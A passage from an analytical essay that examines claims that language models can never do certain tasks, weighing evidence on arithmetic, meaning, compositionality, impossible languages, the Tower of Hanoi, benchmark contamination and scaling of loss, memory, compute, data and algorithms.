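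These limits seem to apply to people too. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, that person could be on the list with the models, and the same argument would apply. Penrose would reject that premise, but he would still have to show that people can solve the halting problem, and there is little sign that they can. For example, a short program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop if it finds one. To know whether the program stops, someone would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and which mathematicians failed to settle for well over two centuries.

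Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This is a capacity limit, and human brains are finite too. Both people and models can look up facts they haven't stored, such as telephone numbers in a directory.

Some related theorems apply to people without assuming that they are computers. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, traces most of the limits on deduction to diagonal arguments combined with the liar's paradox. It concludes that these limits rule out absolute guarantees of security, a much higher standard than human performance. The survey also describes David Wolpert's work on the limits of anything that observes, predicts or controls the world while being part of it. An extension of that work concludes that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely,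 a limit that applies to people as well as computers.

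## Experiments on tasks said to be beyond language models

One success by a language model refutes the claim that no language model will ever do a task, but a failure shows only that one system failed under one set of conditions. Suppose a model fails in each of 100 independent attempts. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 100 only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. This is good evidence about that model with that prompt, but the next model, or a better prompt, might succeed every time.

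A success counts against the claim that an approach can never do a task only if the system uses that approach, the model has not memorized the answer, and a lucky guess is unlikely.

### "Three plus five equals"

GPT-3 had already refuted Bender and Koller's prediction about this sum, which covered every "pure" language model, when they presented their paper in July 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports tests in which the model received some worked examples and then a new sum. It got every two-digit addition right, along with 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions, 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions. It got only about one in ten five-digit problems right. The researchers also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from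 failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than a failure to recall a stored answer.

GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so this success came from a "pure" language model in the required sense. Later models are far better at mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann report gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by 2026 mathematicians were using language models to solve open research problems. But those models had also been trained in other ways, so GPT-3 remains the better counterexample.

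In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) suggests that Bender and Koller overlooked inductive bias. Countless theories fit any body of text, but a learner that favours simple ones may find the theory that matches the world the text describes. Guerzhoy compares this to how Kepler worked out the motion of the planets without being able to interact with them, relying heavily on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

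### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller argued more broadly that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can handle small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

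Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked for advice about a bear, but language models now answer such questions sensibly. However, they defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Someone who accepts that definition can grant that a model gives excellent advice about bears and still deny that it has learned what "bear" means, so no performance test can settle the question.

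*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People have never perceived a prime number or a quark, and text contains plenty about how such concepts relate. Others point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. Ellie Pavlick proposes examining models' internal representations for the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

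A more recent argument gives part of Bender and Koller's position a mathematical form. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, asked how often a listener who receives only an utterance U can recover the meaning M that the speaker intended in a context C. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is one bit for a choice between two equally likely options and two bits for a choice among four:

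> H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has only the words. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the amount that the context would clear up. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

> p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

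where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Mandarin speakers, for instance, often leave out the subject of a sentence. Suppose that someone writes the Mandarin for "already ate", and that four people are equally likely to be the one who ate. The uncertainty is two bits, and the formula gives a limit of 25 per cent. No amount of training would raise it.

The limit applies to people too. A person who found the same message on a scrap of paper could only guess who had eaten. The theorem also counts earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot can usually read that conversation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to do worse than a person who reads the same text, though a person in the room has an advantage over both. Cheng and Cotterell add that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, because people's ratings of their answers supply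 some information about whether communication succeeded.

### Recombining familiar parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences do. But a neural network could have one unit that represents "John loves Mary" and no way to represent the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could explain why human thought is systematic only if they used structured representations, which would make them just another way of building a symbol-processing machine.

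This argument was about how to explain the mind, but it also suggested a test of performance. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, the leading design for language before the transformer, to translate simple commands into actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80 per cent of the roughly 20,000 possible commands, the networks translated more than 99 per cent of the rest correctly.

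Lake and Baroni then left particular combinations out of the training commands. In one test, the training commands included "walk twice", "run twice" and many longer commands, but "jump" appeared only on its own. A child who knows what "twice" means would have no trouble with "jump twice". The best network got about 1 per cent of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right. In another test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed between 24 and 48. The best score was about 21 per cent.

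In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a very different result after training a small transformer on a long series of miniature invented languages, each with its own words and rules. In every language the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations, so its training covered recombining words in general and not just one set of commands. They then compared it with 25 people on the same kind of task. Participants had to work out from 14 examples that, for instance, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the previous word's circle three times. People interpreted about 81 per cent of the new instructions correctly and the network about 82 per cent, and the two made similar kinds of mistakes. The same training method reduced the error rate on the "jump" test to below 1 per cent, though the network still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training.

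This result may not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an architecture that had to be systematic. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because its training rewarded that, and a network of the same design with different training might not. In a 2025 paper subtitled *Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Tim Woydt and colleagues argue that such networks are systematic only in a narrow sense. A defender can reply that children also get years of practice at recombining words. If the network has learned to process symbols internally, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it fits the second half of their dilemma. That would support their theory of the mind, but it would not limit what the network can do.

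The result refutes the claim that a standard network can never match people at recombining parts in tasks of this kind. It also shows how much a network's abilities depend on training. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes another example. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned a shortcut based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

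By 2026 critics were using much stranger tests. In one, a model has to pretend that "glart" is both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", and then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added a caveat about which noun would be the subject. Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend judging models by single prompts, and a question that puzzles linguists is also a poor measure of ordinary human ability.

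### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar that limits the languages a child can acquire. No known language, for example, has a rule that puts the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. In their 2023 essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also claimed that ChatGPT and similar programs learn such impossible languages as easily as real ones, and are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Chomsky said elsewhere that this "can't be modified", so the claim is about the approach and not just one product.

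Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by rewriting a collection of English text according to unnatural rules. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times per version, and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The sentence "Anna feeds the small grey cat" illustrates some of the rules:

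| Rule | Result | How well GPT-2 learned it |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | grey the feeds cat Anna small | Worst of all |
| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | small Anna cat the grey feeds | Next worst |
| Odd-numbered words first, then even-numbered | Anna the grey feeds small cat | Nearly as well as English |
| Whole sentence reversed | cat grey small the feeds Anna | Nearly as well as ordinary order |
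| Verb ending placed four words late | Anna feed the small grey cat -s | Almost as well as the normal position |

The models always did best on English or the version closest to it. Because the differences for the late verb ending were small, Kallini and colleagues also measured how strongly the models predicted the ending at the correct point. The models predicted it more strongly, and learned to do so sooner, when it directly followed the verb. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 favours natural languages, and suggested that the reason is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict one another to appear close together.

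*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the same results support Chomsky. The random scramble had no structure to learn, and the fixed scramble amounted to a different language for each sentence length, so any learner would have struggled. The models learned several other impossible languages almost as well as English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) explains a further problem that Tim Hunter found. The ending is next to its verb in the natural version but four words away in the unnatural one. The models may have done worse on the unnatural version because of the distance, not the counting. A fair comparison would use a natural rule that also links distant words.

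In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended the experiment to nine languages and six unnatural rules, for a total of 54 comparisons. GPT-2 learned the real language better in 28 of them, about the 27 expected by chance, and in most cases the learning curves were nearly the same. Swapping the first and third words of every sentence usually made a language no harder to learn, or even slightly easier. Difficulty depended much more on the language than on the rule. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages.

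Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used different training settings, and they accept that this might explain the disagreement. Counting wins also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports an intermediate result, a "soft preference" for real languages with considerable overlap between real and impossible ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap between natural and reversed text, where Ziv and colleagues found almost none. Its final training loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.83 for natural text and 1.81 for reversed text, but these figures come from only one training run each. Results that change this much with the set-up are weak support for any general claim, including Chomsky's.

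Larger models may be closer to what Chomsky described. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports experiments with GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 in which increasing their size made models less sensitive to unnatural structure. They learned impossible languages as long as the altered sentences kept their meaning.

Leivada and colleagues questioned the use of probabilities to measure models' grammatical knowledge. They tested eight models on sentences such as "John was craving a glass of water cold", which is ungrammatical, and "John was craving a glass of cold laptops", which is grammatical but absurd. The models assigned even lower probabilities to the absurd sentences than to the ungrammatical ones, so a low probability doesn't show that a model classes a sentence as ungrammatical. The models may still distinguish the two kinds of sentence in a way that this single measure doesn't capture.

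Even if Chomsky and his co-authors were entirely right about learning, language models could still use English as well as people do. A pianist who could also play with the keyboard reversed would be no worse at playing normally. People are also less limited than the argument suggests. Futrell and Mahowald point to an experiment in which people learned the rules of an impossible version of Italian. The dispute matters a great deal for whether language models are good theories of how children learn, but much less for what the models can do. On the first question, Bowers and Mitchell add that models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears.

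### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

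To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so two take three, three take seven, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. At about ten tokens a move, the answers soon become very long:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
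| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

The models did well with up to about five disks, but their accuracy then fell, reaching zero by about ten. As the puzzles neared this size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for much longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They did not claim that language models could never solve these puzzles, but many commentators took the paper as proof that such models cannot reason.

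Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the language model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen had started it partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes, but two of its objections were sound. The first was that Apple had allowed at most 64,000 tokens, too few to list the solution for 13 or more disks. Some models had stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one correctly. The second objection concerned a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it.

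These objections don't explain all the failures. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit even if a model lists the moves twice, once while thinking and once in the answer. The models had also failed at the river puzzle with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025 and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. But when the researchers used only solvable cases of the river puzzle, models solved it with more than 100 pairs.

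Apple's researchers gave no scores for people on the same puzzles. Writing out the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi at one move a second would take a person more than nine hours, and few people would do it without a mistake, so a model could match people working with pen and paper without being perfect. The failures also don't show a limit of the architecture, because proofs about transformers that write out intermediate steps imply that some setting of the weights would carry out the procedure correctly.

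### Errors that accumulate

A model's score can fall suddenly to zero without a sudden loss of ability, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle in 86 per cent of attempts (0.995³¹), the eight-disk puzzle in 28 per cent and the ten-disk puzzle in 0.6 per cent. Apple made 25 attempts at each size, so such a model would probably have scored zero on ten disks. A constant error rate cannot fully explain the fall, since Apple also found that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in larger puzzles than in smaller ones.

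Yann LeCun turned the same arithmetic into a general argument against language models in lectures from 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer has n tokens, then

> P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong and that nobody can fix this without a major redesign, which makes the argument a capability denial. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 32,767 steps without an error is 0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷, or about 4 per cent. But small improvements in accuracy per step have large effects. At 99.9999 per cent, the chance is about 97 per cent.

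The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors in half its attempts, while in the other half each step goes wrong with probability 0.0002. The average error rate is still 0.0001 per step, but the model now succeeds at least half the time instead of 4 per cent of the time. When errors cluster like this, flawless answers are more common than the formula predicts.

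LeCun's argument also depends on the assumption that mistakes are final. But a model that checks its work can notice a mistake and correct it, as a person can. If checking corrects 99 of every 100 errors, an error rate of one in 10,000 falls to one in a million. However, in a 2025 study of long tasks, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to make mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, and that larger size alone did not fix this. Models that wrote out a chain of thought before each step largely avoided the problem.

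*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which Elliot Meyerson and colleagues published in November 2025, describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error. The work was divided into 1,048,575 questions, one for each move. Each question gave a small language model the current position, the previous move and the method, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion.

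Voting works because it makes rare errors much rarer. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the first answer to get k votes ahead is right with probability

> pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With p = 0.998 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about eight in a billion, so the chance of making no errors over a million moves is better than 99 per cent. Without voting, the expected number of errors is about 2,100. Independence between replies helps the model here, because voting would achieve little if every reply to a question repeated the same mistake.

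This result clearly contradicts the claim that systems built around language models cannot complete long tasks because errors accumulate. It does not show that a model can plan a long task, because the researchers supplied the method and had already divided the puzzle into equal pieces. Many tasks don't divide so neatly. A novelist, for instance, cannot choose each sentence by vote without knowing where the plot is going. A critic could also say that a language model did not solve the puzzle on its own, which raises the question of what counts as the same approach.

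### When high scores mislead

A high score can exaggerate a model's ability when the test questions were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Landgrebe and Smith describe work by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models reproduced the hidden option. They had probably seen the questions before, because a question has countless possible wrong answers and knowing the subject would not help much in guessing which one was hidden. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

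Writing new questions, as Kosinski did for false-belief tasks, is a better safeguard. Zhuang Chen and colleagues also wrote a new set of theory-of-mind tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that models still did better than chance on these, so the models had not merely memorized the older tests. They also report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task, so the published tests had overstated its ability.

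The most prominent recent case is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from public software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own automatic tests. Leading models were scoring nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

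Tests that reject working solutions lower models' scores, while memorized solutions raise them. If all 82 flawed problems wrongly rejected working solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so a score near 80 per cent does not precisely measure how well a model programs, and a gain of a few points near the top might reflect better programming or more memorization.

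A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes problems from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it appeared, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith treat this gap as evidence that models cope badly with unfamiliar problems, but acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need old and new problems of equal difficulty, and scores from human programmers on both.

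## Measurements of memory, compute, data and algorithms

When a model fails a fair test, its defenders often reply that it only needed more of some resource. Testing that reply means naming the resource, measuring how performance changes as it grows, estimating how much a model would need to match people, and finding out whether anyone could supply that much. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on the seating problem, for example, each doubling of the rearrangements took about five more layers, so sixteen times as many should take about twenty more, which engineers can easily add. Few abilities depend on a resource so predictably. AI companies measure most carefully how well a model predicts text.

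### A formula for prediction error

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. The model's loss on a text is the average over all the tokens, also called log-perplexity.

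In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

> loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These are historical figures for one design and one collection of text, so they don't predict the loss of a current model, but the shape of the curve is still instructive. The group's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

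> 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With the number of weights fixed, more data would change the loss as follows:

| Training tokens | Data term, B/Dᵇ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.773 |

Each doubling of the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, so halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. Even unlimited text would leave the loss at 1.773, because a network of this size can't represent everything there is to learn from the text.

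E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited data, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. This limit applies to people too: after "Her telephone number is", nobody who doesn't know her can guess the next digit. The value of E is uncertain because no model has come close enough to it to measure it directly. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the 2022 results and got an E of about 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. On their figures, doubling the data removes 22 per cent of the data term.

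### What a fall in loss leaves out

The tokens that decide whether a model completes a task may be rare. Suppose a model's probability for the right next step in difficult proofs rises from 10 to 90 per cent, and such steps make up one token in 100,000. The loss falls by only (ln 9)/100,000, or about 0.00002. Slightly better prediction of web page layouts might lower the loss far more without making the model more useful. The formula can't be used to work out which tasks a model could do at a loss of 1.8 but not at 1.9.

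It also describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A table by the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, lists o3 at 147, which hardly changes the comparison.

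Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect across 19 open-weight models. Scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the improvement (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading companies' private models. As an extreme example of how loosely perplexity and capability can be connected, Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero.

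Abilities may keep improving after a loss curve levels off, and a particular ability may not appear even if loss falls steeply. The other resources need separate measurements.

### Context and lasting memory

A language model's context, meaning the text it can keep in view, and its weights both have shortcomings as memory.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that a model can use much less context than its developers advertise. One of their reasons is that long documents are scarce in the training text, so a model gets little practice with distant positions. Another comes from the arithmetic of attention, which shares out a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in view. If one relevant token scores s points higher than each of the other n − 1, its share is

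> eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

The relevant token in a context of n tokens needs a score lead of ln(n − 1) to receive half of the total attention. That is 6.9 points for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million, so making the context a thousand times longer only doubles the required lead. Similar passages are a worse problem than length. In a novel where six men might be the heroine's father, several passages will score nearly as high as the right one.

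Some measurements support the complaint. In 2024 Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia tested 17 models that accepted at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. But companies have since replaced those models, and the limit has risen a long way, as capacity limits normally do. A context of 128,000 tokens holds a novel of ordinary length, and in 2024 Google offered one of a million tokens, enough for *War and Peace*.

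The lack of lasting learning is harder to dismiss. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it picks up during a conversation once the text leaves its context. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is why models make poor employees. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and goes home. Each new student has only written notes about what went wrong, and nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

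One reply is to give models longer contexts. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for fifty years takes in about 550 million words, or roughly 730 million tokens. That is 730 times the size of a million-token context, so storing a lifetime of language doesn't look impossible. Models can also keep notes in files and search them later, which works well for facts such as a client's address but less well for know-how that people can't put into words, which is Patel's point about the saxophone.

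Engineers can also retrain a model on its own experience, but updating the weights on new material tends to damage what the network learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the damage but requires more computing. No theorem rules out a method that needs less, so the model may need a better algorithm rather than more storage. A fair test would compare how quickly a model and a newly hired person reduce their errors over six months in the same job. If the person's errors fell by half and the model's stayed level even with ample notes, more storage would be unlikely to help.

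### Physical limits on computing

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that people who forecast AGI forget that computation is physical. Moving numbers from memory to the circuits that use them takes more time and energy than the arithmetic does. Dettmers held that graphics chips' performance per dollar had peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from tricks that work only once, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. He thought perhaps one or two years of useful scaling remained, and he expected progress to stall after that because steady progress requires exponentially growing resources.

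Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip could do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number. A model that writes a token for a single user needs each weight for just one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does only about 0.3 per cent of the operations it could. If 300 people use the model at once, each weight the chip fetches can serve all of them, and the chip is almost fully used. Memory bandwidth is a real constraint, but how much it slows the chip depends on how engineers organize the work.

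A few days later, Dan Fu, who works on chip software at Together AI, made a broader version of this reply. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu thinks that engineers vastly underuse existing chips, and that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold improvement. Plushcap's summary of his essay, *Research POV*, puts hardware use in leading training runs at only about 20 per cent of capacity. Perfect use would then give five times the compute, so a tenfold gain would also need newer chips or simpler arithmetic. Under the 2022 formula, five times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.937 to about 1.884.

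Dettmers and Fu debated the question on *The End of GPU Scaling?* (The MAD Podcast, January 2026). Dettmers stressed the movement of data, and Fu stressed the performance that engineers have yet to use. They disagree about how much room is left, which is a question about a capacity limit, despite the title of Dettmers's essay. Human-level performance is also physically possible, since a brain manages it on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what one H100 draws. Dettmers could answer that a brain keeps its memory and processing in the same place and that digital chips do not. But this would limit his argument to one kind of hardware, and he would still have to show that such hardware cannot do enough.

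Dettmers's deadline has not passed, so the events of 2026 don't settle whether he is right. Leading models improved quickly during the year, which is evidence against an early stall. But most of his argument is about chips, and a model can improve without better chips.

### How much text there is

Gary Marcus called deep learning "data hungry" in a 2018 critique. He gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. A person who hears the definition knows at once whether they have any schmisters. The networks of the time could not learn from a definition and often needed thousands or millions of examples. Language models can now use an invented word correctly after reading one definition, so Marcus's example no longer shows a limit. However, they acquired this skill by training on a huge amount of text, so they still need a lot of data, but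 they need it earlier, during pretraining.

Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run the BabyLM contest, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution shaped. The models also learn far more than any child does, including dozens of human languages, several programming languages and specialist subjects such as tax law. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, entrants could train on no more than 100 million words. The winning designs still did better than models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which were largely about grammar. So a network can learn much of English grammar from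 about as many words as a child encounters, though neither a network nor a child can learn the world's facts from so few.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that facts will always be a problem, because a fact that follows from no pattern has to appear in the training data. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, a permitted error rate ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, they put the number of examples needed at no less than a constant times

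> (m/ε²) log(m/δ)

They call the requirement prohibitive. A million facts would need about 1.8 × 10¹¹ examples, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent and the constant taken as one. Doubling the number of facts would slightly more than double the number of examples needed, which is much slower growth than in proofs that a task is unlearnable. People also can't know arbitrary facts they have never encountered.

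In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. In 2022 members of the same group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They revised the date partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material, and partly because models can improve when trained on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on a text up to four times worked almost as well as training on an equal total amount of new text.

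Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would reduce the data term in the 2022 formula from 0.084 to 0.036. Developers therefore have a worthwhile but limited gain left in public text, after which they need another source, such as practice. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones without new text from people. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which includes such training. Models can get far less practice where checking is slow or depends on judgement, as in running a school for a year. The argument that data will run short is still a good one for such work.

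### Better algorithms

A better algorithm gets more out of the same data and compute, so critics who think the present approach is wasteful usually measure sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence should be judged this way and published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule and then a new grid to complete. People solve most of them in a minute or two. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a version of o3 scored 76 per cent, which refuted the idea that language models could not pick up new rules from a few examples, but it needed 172 times as much compute to reach 88 per cent.

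Measured gains in algorithms have been large. Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute a language model needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. More recently, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price of compute fell about six times more slowly, so cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of the drop.

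These prices, however, depend on business as well as technology. One reader commenting on the article pointed out that AI companies lose money and may be subsidizing their customers. Another thought that the cost of finishing open-ended work, with its retries and human checking, would fall much more slowly than the cost of answering test questions. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold two years later. Falling prices matter to claims of "never" mainly when a system can already do a task at an absurd price, because reaching an old score more cheaply is not a new ability. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million would cost about $455 after three years, if the rate held.

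*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured as loss. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses are below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct next token, and 0.76 to 47 per cent, so the improvement behind the mathematical results looks modest in these terms.

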